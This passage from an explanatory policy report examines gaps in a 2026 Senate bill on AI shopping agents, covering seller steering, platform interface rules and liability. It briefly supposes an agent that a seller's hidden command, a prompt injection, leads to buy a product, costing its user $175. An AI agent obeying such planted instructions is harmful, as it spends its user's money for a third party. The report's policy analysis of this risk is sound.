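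Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Warner could reintroduce it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed the introduced bill and describes the same main duties as in the June draft: no self-dealing or foreseeable harm, prudent care, auditable records and no waiver.

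Neither version deals with sellers who steer agents. The nearest rule in the draft forbids large platforms from changing an interface if the purpose or substantial effect is to unreasonably undermine agents' access. A marketplace that redesigned its pages so that agents couldn't read the weights might break this rule. The seller of bag B wouldn't, because it doesn't run the platform and wants agents to have access. The draft would also set up a working group on harm from agents that act because of fraud, misuse or mistake, but the group's task would be to protect businesses and the government, with no mention of users.

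Davis Wright Tremaine lists prompt injection and the manipulation of agents among the questions the bill leaves open. The firm expects sellers to aim more of their persuasion at agents if agents start ignoring ordinary advertising, and it thinks regulators may struggle to distinguish persuasion from interference. The bill also has no rule about who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. If a hidden command made an agent buy bag B, the FTC could ask whether the provider's safeguards were reasonable. The user would have to rely on other laws to get her $175 back, and the FTC would have to use its existing powers to pursue the seller.
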